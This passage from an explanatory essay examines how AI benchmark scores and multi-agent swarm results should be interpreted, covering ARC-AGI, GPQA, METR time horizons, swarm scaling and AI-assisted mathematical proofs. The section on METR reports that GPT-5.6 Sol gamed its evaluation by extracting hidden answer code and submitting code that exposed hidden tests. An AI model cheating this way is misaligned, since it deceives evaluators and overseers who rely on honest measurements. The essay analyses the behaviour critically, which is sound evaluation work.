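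This is why sampling helps most where a computer can verify the answers, for example by running a program against tests or checking a formal proof. Nobody has a comparable checker for a policy report like the one Uplift produced. A majority vote among the sampled answers can replace a checker, but it fails when the most common answer is wrong.

Repeated sampling helps only on questions that the model sometimes gets right. A model that always solves one question in twenty and never solves the other nineteen scores 5 per cent whether it gets one attempt or 100. Real models fall somewhere between this and having the same chance on every question. In OpenAI's results for SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of tasks in one attempt and 68.7 per cent within four. If it had had the same chance on every task, it would have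 solved about 96 per cent within four attempts, so it evidently failed many of the same tasks every time.

### Thousands of programs per puzzle

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used large-scale sampling from OpenAI's GPT-4o to solve puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original set of grid puzzles. For each puzzle, his system had the model write 2,048 small programs that might turn the input grids into the output grids. It then tested the programs on the puzzle's worked examples, since any program that failed to reproduce them was wrong.

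ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives Greenblatt's system 43 per cent on the semi-private puzzles and GPT-4o alone 5 per cent. The system scored almost the same on the public puzzles, 42 per cent, so Greenblatt had not simply tuned it to puzzles he could see. By contrast, the program that won a 2020 competition scored 39 per cent on the public set and 17 per cent on the semi-private one.

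The increase from 5 to 43 per cent is impressive but much smaller than the simple formula would predict. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance on every puzzle, 2,048 attempts would almost always include a right answer. For more than half of the puzzles, either none of the programs was right or the system chose a wrong one that fitted the examples. ARC Prize later compared this approach to OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, whose accuracy on mathematics problems rose steadily only as the computing budget grew exponentially. The foundation argued that accuracy can keep rising with more computing as long as something outside the model can verify the answer.

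### A judge that reads every attempt

On ARC-AGI-2, the second set of grid puzzles, the worked examples are a weaker check on an answer because several rules may fit them all. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that uses AI models as judges instead. Johan Land, an independent researcher, had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produce up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle. Some candidates came from a text version of the puzzle, some from a picture, and some from programs the models wrote.

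Three copies of GPT-5.2 then each read all the candidates, along with the reasoning behind them, and named a first and second choice. They could also combine parts of several candidates into a new answer. A first choice earned two points and a second choice one. The system submitted the two answers with the most points, because ARC-AGI-2 allows two guesses.

Land had tried simpler judges. One selected for logical reasoning, but reasoning can be logical and still rest on a rule that fits the examples and fails on the test. Another favoured themes that recurred across candidates, which was a mistake on the hardest puzzles, where the most common answer was often wrong. On 167 public test grids, the final judges' choices solved seven more than a majority vote would have, a gain of about four percentage points. Most of the system's lead over single models therefore probably came from the number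 and variety of its candidates.

The lead was large. In February 2026 ARC Prize announced a verified score of 72.9 per cent, at $38.99 per puzzle. The next best entry, GPT-5.2 Pro, had 54.2 per cent at $15.72. GPT-5.2 at its highest ordinary setting had 52.9 per cent at $1.90, so Land's system paid about twenty times as much for 20 extra points. (Land attributes some of the cost to failed requests. On the public puzzles he measured 76.1 per cent at $19.69.)

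The lead didn't last long. Land writes that by the time of the announcement, models released since his December submission had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. In OpenAI's table from September 2026, five single models from OpenAI and Anthropic score between 89 and 95 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Land expected this. He presents the design as his contribution and thinks it would also raise the scores of stronger models, though by less.

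The newer scores also need some caution. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, while solving a puzzle, used the test's standard number-to-colour mapping, which the prompt had not given. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that recent models have trained on a great deal of ARC material, whether or not their developers intended it. It also notes that a model may use tools behind the developer's interface, where outside testers can't see them. Some of what now counts as a single model's ability would have counted as a harness a few years ago. For example, researchers first added step-by-step reasoning around a model, and OpenAI later built it into o1.

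### A consensus product's press release

CollectivIQ (2026) claimed in an August press release to have the highest published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The company's product sends a question to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and up to ten other models, compares their replies and returns a combined answer. According to the release, an independent report by Ten Point Data found that the product answered 96.4 per cent of the questions correctly, 26 points above the "human PhD baseline".

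The test has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a percentage point. In OpenAI's table, published a month later, Astra scores 96.0 per cent on its own, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.6. CollectivIQ therefore leads Astra by less than one question and Sol by about four. The margin of error is nearly three points in either direction. The release says that the product used older models, which would make the result more interesting, but it doesn't identify them. It also doesn't give the cost, the number of attempts or the rule for combining answers, which it calls a proprietary algorithm.

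The comparison with people has the same problem as Thinkscape's IQ of 128, because it compares a group's answer with a baseline for individuals. A panel of ten scientists who could compare their answers would be a better match for ten models.

CollectivIQ also presents its product as good at signalling uncertainty. On another test, Humanity's Last Exam, it reports a calibration error of 0.41, compared with 0.57 for standard models. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a system is and how often it is right. An error of 0.41 would be an improvement, but an average gap of about 41 percentage points would still be very bad.

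### When a model fools the checker

A checker can also fail because the model exploits it. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, and an AI may finish a ten-hour task in minutes (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

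Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it submitted intermediate versions of its work that contained code to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
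|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The estimates differ so much partly because METR's tasks are too short. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest take a person about a day. METR fits a curve to the results and, if the model succeeds on most of the long tasks, has to extend that curve beyond them. A simplified version of the curve is

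$$P(\text{success on a task of } t \text{ hours})=\frac{1}{1+t/H}$$

where $H$ is the horizon. Under this formula, a model that completes 59 per cent of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours. At 90 per cent the horizon is 72 hours, and at 97 per cent it is 259. Near the top of the test, reclassifying a handful of attempts can multiply the result, which is the ceiling effect in another form.

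METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI shared that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even the cheating rate depends partly on the harness. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

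Counting the cheating as failure is right for judging whether a model can do the work. The same attempts are also evidence of what it might do to a poorly secured computer, since finding hidden source code takes skill. In either case, the 270-hour figure does not measure how long a project Sol could complete without cheating.

### What a report of a score should state

Reports should give a composite system's score with its cost, at the prices others would have to pay. ARC Prize already does this. Its testing policy uses retail prices and requires a label for the harness behind each ARC-AGI-3 result. The policy also caps a run at $10,000, but every Astra run exceeded that cap, so reports should also mention exceptions.

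The number of attempts should include whole runs of the test as well as samples per question. OpenAI's table gives the highest score at any reasoning effort. If six runs differ only by chance, the best will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations above the true value. ARC Prize runs each setting once without averaging, so some oddities in its results may be luck, such as Astra doing better with no reasoning than with a little in the Standard harness. Live Science reports that an embargoed draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6 per cent for ARC-AGI-3, while the published page gave 99.9. ARC Prize measured those two figures at maximum and at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better run.

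Readers also need to know the rule for selecting answers. Counting a question as solved when any of 100 answers is right measures something different from scoring only the one answer a user would have received. If a model chose the answer, the report should identify that model and the information it was given.

The human baseline should involve comparable resources. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the ARC-AGI-3 games, which is true by construction, because a game entered the test only if at least two of its ten players finished it. That figure describes what somebody in a group of ten can do. For a typical person the figure is lower, as OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

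Astra's best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed, so $342 would pay about nineteen people to attempt a game, even if all of them completed it. Anyone claiming that Astra is superhuman for its price should compare it with the best of those nineteen. ARC Prize's paper describes something close to this baseline, a record of the fewest actions that any first-time player needed on each level.

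## Whether many agents together think better than one

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a swarm of about 10,000 AI agents had solved a famous problem in mathematics. A group can outperform its members in three different ways, and only one of them involves better thinking, so a swarm that solves such a problem is not necessarily working as one enormous mind.

- **Speed.** The members divide the work, so the group finishes sooner. Ten translators can finish a ten-chapter book in roughly the time one of them needs for a chapter.
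- **Extra tries.** Every member attempts the whole task, and one success is enough. Ten people searching a house for a lost key will probably find it even if nine of them look in the wrong rooms.
- **Joint solutions.** Members combine what they know or correct one another, and the group reaches an answer that none of them would have reached alone.

When the members of a swarm are copies of one AI model, a single agent with a notebook and unlimited time could do each member's work in turn, so in principle it could reach any answer the swarm could. A useful comparison between the swarm and an agent working alone therefore limits resources and gives the single agent the same total resources as the swarm.

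Speed and extra tries could still amount to collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because his definition concerns a group's joint performance, however the group achieves it. A swarm that did a decade's work of the world's research institutes in a month, across many fields, would have a strong claim to the label, even if no single agent in it thought better than a good graduate student. Extra tries would count too, as long as somebody could tell the successes from the failures. In either case, the swarm would have to beat universities and firms by a wide margin.

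### How current swarms work

Until recently, people designed teams of AI agents by hand. A typical team had a planner that split up the task, workers that each did a part, and a final agent that assembled the result. Noam Brown, the public face of OpenAI's research on swarms of agents, thought the field relied on methods that needed too much human guidance, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, which drew on his interviews.

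OpenAI now trains some of its models in environments with other agents. The models get tools to message one another, and the training encourages them to reach objectives together. Brown called this very difficult. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. He mainly credits more general and powerful models for the improvement, and hasn't said what else OpenAI changed.

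Agents trained this way can divide the work themselves. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and formed teams without anyone telling them to. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages on a message board. The swarm had several leaders, which seem to have become leaders mostly because of information they came across and shared. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, a writer who teaches managers admits to having wrongly expected that people would have to design such organisations for some time yet.

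Moonshot, a Chinese company, chose a more centralised design for its model Kimi K2.5, in which an orchestrator decides how to split a task and starts the sub-agents. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* explains that only the orchestrator learns during training, while the sub-agents stay fixed. Each sub-agent reads its own part of the material and returns only its results, so the orchestrator doesn't have to read everything. Moonshot advertises up to 100 sub-agents and results 4.5 times faster than working through the steps in order. Doubleword's *agent swarm* also cites a gain of 17.8 points over a single agent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. These figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them, though web research is work that a swarm ought to do well.

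### The case for swarms

Swarms of agents may be a new way to turn computing power into performance. *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster* presents them as the next step after more training data, more training and the longer thinking of models like o1. A single agent has to think one step after another, and its context eventually fills up. A hundred agents each have their own context, so together they can read more than one agent can hold.

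OpenAI and two research partners used thousands of AI agents to analyze data from millions of mouse brain cells. Each agent studied how a change to one gene affected the cells and searched the literature for an explanation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. The agents finished in 32 minutes. The team estimated that the same review would take people months to a year.

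With the largest workload, a single agent cited 11 references and the swarm cited more than 700. Experts who didn't know which system had written which report preferred the swarm's 75 per cent of the time, which is better evidence of good analysis than the number of references. Still, the task could be divided by gene, and thousands of agents can use far more computing than one. The experiment is good evidence of the swarm's speed and wide reading. It would be better evidence of joint problem-solving if the single agent had worked through the genes one by one with the same total computing.

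Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 with different numbers of agents. Understanding AI reports that the largest gain came between one agent and ten, with much smaller gains beyond that. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mostly made the work faster.

Although Brown specialises in multi-agent AI, he is cautious about the mathematical result as well. He said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tried this because such runs are so expensive. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, giving most of it to the underlying model.

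### Naam's ladder of diminishing returns

The futurist Ramez Naam argues in an October 2026 essay that adding agents speeds up work a lot but helps much less with solving harder problems. He describes several ways output can grow with input. In the simplest, output is proportional to $N^{a}$, where $N$ is the number of agents and $a$ describes how well their efforts add up.

| Exponent | Agents needed to double one agent's output | Output of 10,000 agents, compared with one |
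|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss) | 2 | 10,000 times |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 32 | 6.3 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 2.5 times |

Logarithmic returns are worse still, because each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount. If 10 agents score 50 on a test and 100 agents score 55, 1,000 agents would score 60. With sub-logarithmic returns, the next tenfold increase might add only two points, and the one after that almost none. Naam concludes that the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic or sub-logarithmic gains on harder problems. The results for Opus 5.5 roughly fit this pattern.

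He disputes the prediction that AI systems will improve AI faster and faster until they reach superintelligence. Such predictions are often based on models in which research output rises strongly with the number of researchers. In one by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, doubling the effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, if the level of the software stays the same. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in labour would speed up progress about 570 times. Logarithmic returns, by contrast, would be too weak to keep AI progress accelerating.

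Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If a power law connected the two, its exponent would be about 0.1. These figures are only loosely relevant to swarms, since the extra tokens could have gone into longer thinking or into work other than experiments. They do suggest that a large increase in activity can produce a much smaller increase in useful results.

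Naam says in the essay that there is less experimental data than he would like, that the returns may change, and that he will need to adjust his view as evidence comes in. He thinks whether groups of agents can make conceptual breakthroughs is a harder question, and he leaves it open. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, wonders how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving so quickly.

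Ceiling effects can also make returns look smaller than they are, and a few extra points may matter a great deal if they come from problems nobody had solved before.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, is less pessimistic about how well agents work in parallel. He uses a parameter economists call "stepping on toes", which plays the same role as the exponent in the table. Understanding AI reports his estimate for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol as 0.5 to 0.7, close to what economists find for human teams. By that estimate, 10,000 agents would do 100 to 630 times as much work as one. Ord's figure is compatible with Naam's because it describes how much sooner a group finishes a task, not how hard a task it can solve.

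Speed and ability are harder to separate in AI research, because a swarm that runs experiments faster may lead to a cleverer next model, even though the swarm itself is no cleverer. Brown doesn't expect a hundredfold speed-up soon, though he didn't rule out a threefold one. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that forecasts need to consider both how much research effort technology can supply and how much anyone can use at once. The ability to use more at once might also improve, as OpenAI's training of swarms suggests.

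### One agent against several on the same budget

Many experiments that favour teams give the team more computing than the single agent. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model produces while it reasons. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as a film director's birthplace and then the river that runs through it.

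They tested four models from 2025 or earlier in five kinds of team. In the sequential team, a planner broke the question into steps and agents worked through them in order. In the parallel team, agents worked on separate subtasks at the same time. In the debate team, agents answered separately and then criticised each other. The team with assigned roles included a sceptic and a fact extractor. In the ensemble, a judge chose between independent answers. The table shows the average accuracy over all models and both sets of questions.

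| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Debate | Roles | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the models barely reason, so that row matters little. At 1,000 the single agent leads by three points or more. At 10,000 three of the team designs have caught up to within a point, and a team scored slightly higher on some combinations of model and questions. The paper's title is a bit stronger than the last row supports, but the experiment shows quite clearly that splitting a fixed budget among several agents brought no general improvement.

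Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that agents produce from $C$ and pass on. A theorem called the data processing inequality then guarantees that

$$I(Y;C)\ \ge\ I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out a clue from the original but can't add one. An ideal reasoner with the full material would therefore do at least as well as one that saw only the messages.

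Real models aren't ideal reasoners and often overlook things in a long or messy context. To imitate this, Tran and Kiela replaced part of the text with random words. The single agent was still ahead with 30 per cent of the text replaced, but the sequential team did clearly better with 70 per cent replaced, perhaps because working in steps helped filter out the random words. The theorem also assumes that all messages come from the same material $C$. If agents can search the web or run experiments, they bring in new information and the guarantee no longer applies. The experiment used text questions without tools, so it did not test the conditions in which current swarms operate.

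A 2025 study by Yubin Kim and colleagues, as Tran and Kiela summarise it, found that when teams of agents and single agents used the same amount of computing, teams helped mainly with weaker models or harder tasks. The benefit shrank, and sometimes reversed, as the models got better. This fits the idea that weak models need the structure a team provides because they can't plan for themselves as well as strong models can.

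The best evidence that many agents think better than one comes from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley. In their September 2026 paper, as described by Understanding AI, teams scored higher than individual agents on certain benchmarks, even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. If that result holds beyond a few examples, it would fully count as a joint solution. Teams helped most on long tasks where they could check their progress along the way, which makes the paper's results easier to reconcile with Tran and Kiela's findings on short questions.

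### A society of two million agents

MoltBook is a social network for AI agents, with over two million members that post and comment without a common task. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, used it to find out whether collective intelligence appears by itself once a group is large enough. They count a group as collectively intelligent if

$$g(f_1,\dots,f_n,\mathcal{I})>\max_i f_i$$

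Here $f_i$ is what agent $i$ achieves alone, $g$ is what the group achieves, and $\mathcal{I}$ is how its members interact. The group has to beat its best member, as in Rosenberg's standard for Thinkscape.

The researchers disguised their own agents as ordinary members of the platform and had them post tasks with known answers. Some posts contained questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many subjects. Others contained school arithmetic, with the necessary facts spread over several comments. The easiest task was to read the last number in a thread and continue counting.

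| Task | Posts | Posts without any reply | What the replies achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct comment on 4 questions |
| Arithmetic with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 comments correct |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments correct |

On the exam questions, GPT-5.2 alone answered 7.0 per cent correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered 15.7 per cent. Many MoltBook agents run on these two models, yet the society as a whole answered 0.19 per cent correctly. The agents almost never tried to answer. About three quarters of the 111 comments on the questions were superficial or irrelevant, often offering praise or interest instead.

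Only 35 exam questions received comments, which is too few for firm conclusions about discussion. At least one comment was right on 4 of them, and the thread as a whole was right on 3. Working alone, GPT-5.2 solved 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 7. But when Li and colleagues ran both models on the same 35 questions for another comparison, the models solved 3 and 6, so chance could account for much of the gap. The researchers also gave the discussions to nine models as extra reading, after removing any explicit answers. Three models did better, five did worse and one did the same.

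In the arithmetic task, 11 of the 12 comments that attempted a solution were right, so the agents could combine facts from different comments when they tried. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that the main problem was sparse and shallow interaction, not a lack of individual ability.

The MoltBook study is strong evidence against the idea that intelligence emerges from numbers alone. It provides very little evidence about swarms with a shared goal, because MoltBook's agents had no reason to answer the exam questions. Their failure to answer doesn't show that they couldn't work together. The questions may also have been unusually easy to ignore, since a typical post on the platform seems to attract about one round of replies.

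Soha's *200 AI được đưa vào thế giới ảo*, a Vietnamese news report, describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 200 agents in a simulated landscape called SwarmWorld. The agents gather materials and build devices to protect the environment from drought, storms and pollution. The researchers ran the simulation with and without messages between agents. For comparison, they put 100 agents in 100 separate worlds and took the best result on each measure. This is a good baseline because it already includes the benefit of extra tries, so agents sharing a world can beat it only if sharing adds something more.

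Agents in SwarmWorld could build on one another's work without talking, so counting messages would miss this kind of cooperation. For example, one agent made a device that switched on at a humidity setting of 0.35. Another agent copied the device's program into a new device and raised the setting to 0.50 to compare the two.

### Kasparov against the World

In the best-known contest between a crowd and a single expert, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played one game over the internet in 1999 against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had a day per move, and the crowd played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

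The crowd did far better than its typical member could have. Kasparov was rated about 2850. Under the standard rating formula, a decent club player rated 1600 could expect to score about one point in 1,300 games against him. Such a player would probably have been in a losing position by move 20.

But the club players on the World team had help from four young experts, who published their recommendations. The team could discuss these on a message board and analyse positions with chess programs. One of the four, 15-year-old Irina Krush, suggested a surprising queen move on move ten that made the game unusually complicated. She and a group of strong players then did much of the detailed analysis. Voters mostly followed her advice, though they rejected it at least once late in the game.

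A single game isn't enough to determine which part of this arrangement mattered. The voting may have added nothing to the work of a few dozen serious analysts, or even made it worse. To find out, Krush would have had to play Kasparov alone, with the same day per move and the same programs, and both matches would have had to be repeated many times. The result is also weak evidence of the World's strength, because even a player as strong as Kasparov would lose some games with the black pieces, which the World had. And the game can't be used to judge whether the same crowd would have been any good at medicine or law.

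### What decides whether a group gains

*Separable parts* matter most for speed. Suppose a share $s$ of a job has to happen in order, while $N$ agents can divide the rest perfectly. The group then finishes faster than one agent by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/N}$$

If 5 per cent of the work has to happen in order, 100 agents finish about 17 times as fast as one agent, and 10,000 agents still finish just under 20 times as fast.

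Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes one task that divides well and one that doesn't. The first was a search for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. A swarm of 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and found 266 flaws, using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the sections assigned to the independent agents. Within those sections, the swarm and the independent agents found a similar number of flaws per token. The swarm's main advantage was probably its freedom to search where flaws were easy to find, although its agents also built their own tools and specialised.

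Anthropic then had swarms of 10 to 80 agents write a fantasy game together for 12 hours, a task in which one agent's change could break another's work. As the swarms grew, a smaller share of the proposed changes made it into the game, and with the older models that share fell steeply. At 80 agents, the two oldest models proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping each agent to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still merged most of their changes. Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

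Coordination also takes time. A group of 10 agents has 45 possible pairs, and a group of 80 has 3,160. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes an informal test in which 50 agents had three hours to build a civilisation in a video game. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of fertiliser and one block of wheat.

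Extra tries produce usable results when the results are easy to check. In the search for flaws, a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. When people have to do the checking, they can become the bottleneck. Takuya Oikawa (2026), in *マルチエージェントは「チーム」になれるのか*, a column on whether agents can become a team, cites a survey of more than 10,000 software developers by the company Faros AI. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more changes, but their review time rose by 91 per cent.

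In Tran and Kiela's tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 389 of 1,175 questions correctly and the sequential team 337. The team got some questions right that the single agent missed, so at least one of them was right on 461. A checker that always recognised the right answer would therefore have raised the score from 33 to 39 per cent by choosing between the two, though running both would have doubled the token budget.

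*Varied errors* are hard to get from copies of one model. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. When Anthropic asked a swarm to create something impressive, more than half of the agents built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Using different models, instructions or sources of information should make errors more varied, and Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in these tests.

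Discussion can also destroy the variety of views a group starts with. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) argues that enthusiasts for AI swarms cite humanity's collective intelligence but forget its collective stupidity. Researchers from NTT Research and Harvard saw something like this in a game where each agent sees part of a flag and the group has to agree on the country. According to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian report on the study, groups of 16 agents did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses. The best number would presumably differ for other tasks.

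Anthropic tested the problem more directly with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, worse than chance, because they tended to rely on what everyone already knew. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

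## Solved open problems and other stronger evidence

Nobody knew the answer to the problem that OpenAI's swarm started on in September 2026, so the result is a different kind of evidence from a test score. An unknown answer can't leak into a model's training data. Open problems also aren't designed to suit human test-takers, so they have no maximum score just above the level of a clever adult. The comparison group is much stronger too, because specialists have spent whole careers on famous open problems and failed, while people get ten minutes for the matrix test that Uplift took.

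These advantages have limits. A good idea for solving an open problem can leak even though the answer can't, because people discuss unfinished work and type it into AI products. Most of the people who failed to solve these problems also lacked recent methods. If someone publishes a promising approach in 2024, an AI that succeeds in 2026 should be compared with the people who had that approach for two years, not with everyone who failed in the century before.

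### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, the main equation is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\,\Delta u-\nabla p+f$$

where $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity (internal friction) and $f$ an outside force. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that the speed at some point becomes infinite in a finite time. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short while, as Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* recounts. What happens later is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million.

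On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had found a blow-up in the Navier-Stokes equations, in which a smooth outside force drives the flow to infinite speed. The official problem has four versions, and solving any one of them can win the prize. OpenAI claims to have solved the two that allow an outside force, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026). The result leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without one.

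Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours. A hundred of them began with the Euler equations, the simpler case without viscosity, and found blow-ups after roughly 50 hours. This persuaded OpenAI that the harder problem was within reach. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would have cost a customer $15 million. The same money would pay 100 mathematicians $150,000 each for a year, and mathematicians had already spent far more than 100 years of combined work on the problem without solving it.

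OpenAI wrote out its results in full in Lean, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so that software can check every step.

People contributed at least part of the direction. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician working in a personal capacity, had spent about a year on related equations, with Claude and OpenAI's Codex as assistants. They built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 15 August they had obtained blow-ups with a smooth force for the Euler equations, and they published hours before OpenAI did.

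Buckmaster says that OpenAI turned to this problem only after hearing about his work, and that it twice asked him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge works for a competitor. Tom's Hardware reports that he also claims his work in Codex influenced OpenAI's direction. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher whom Buckmaster names, calls the allegations "false and inflammatory".

The origin of the idea of using a force is the part of this dispute that matters for the fourth premise. If OpenAI's staff had heard that somebody was succeeding with forced equations and pointed the agents there, the agents would still have done an enormous amount of hard mathematics, but people would have told them where to look, which can be a large share of the work on an open problem. Even a rumour that a problem is about to be solved helps a researcher choose which of many hopeless-looking problems is worth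 spending $15 million on. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* says that OpenAI started its effort on 1 September amid such rumours about Anthropic.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that two people working with AI assistance, Alpöge and Buckmaster, announced a stronger solution to the problem on 20 November, so solving it may not have required a swarm.

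### Hundreds of manuscripts and the missing failures

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. Understanding AI counted 706 significant results among them. One proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and came with a 199-page explanation written by AI. TNW reported that many of the manuscripts had Lean proofs and that OpenAI said the others could contain errors.

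Luck on a single problem is a poor explanation for so many results, which also show breadth within mathematics. But the number of solved problems is hard to interpret without the number attempted. Solving seven hundred problems out of a thousand would be astonishing, but if a hundred thousand were attempted, the same total might mostly show which problems were easier than they looked. Open problems also differ greatly in how hard people have tried to solve them, from those that have defeated generations of specialists to those that have interested only a few people.

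Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, named after the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, distinguishes what a system solves within a fixed budget from what all attempts together have solved, and the totals differ. In a hypothetical case, if a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving each of 1,000 problems on any attempt, the same model would solve about 10 of them with one attempt at each and about 634 with a hundred attempts at each.

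With Lean as the checker, those 634 would all be real solutions. The larger total is useful for finding out which problems remain open, but comparing two systems, or a system and a university department, requires the total under a fixed budget.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\cdots$$

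Mathematicians extend the function to nearly all complex numbers. It equals zero at the negative even integers, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If so, the number of primes up to $x$ never differs from the value given by a known formula by much more than $\sqrt{x}$.

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. He wrote that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalised version covering a wider family of functions. The next day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof of the original hypothesis as correct.

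A Lean proof can be checked without trusting the AI that wrote it. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in the others. A flawless Lean proof can still mislead if the theorem in the file isn't the famous one, or if the file includes an extra assumption. The reviewers dealt with both possibilities. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

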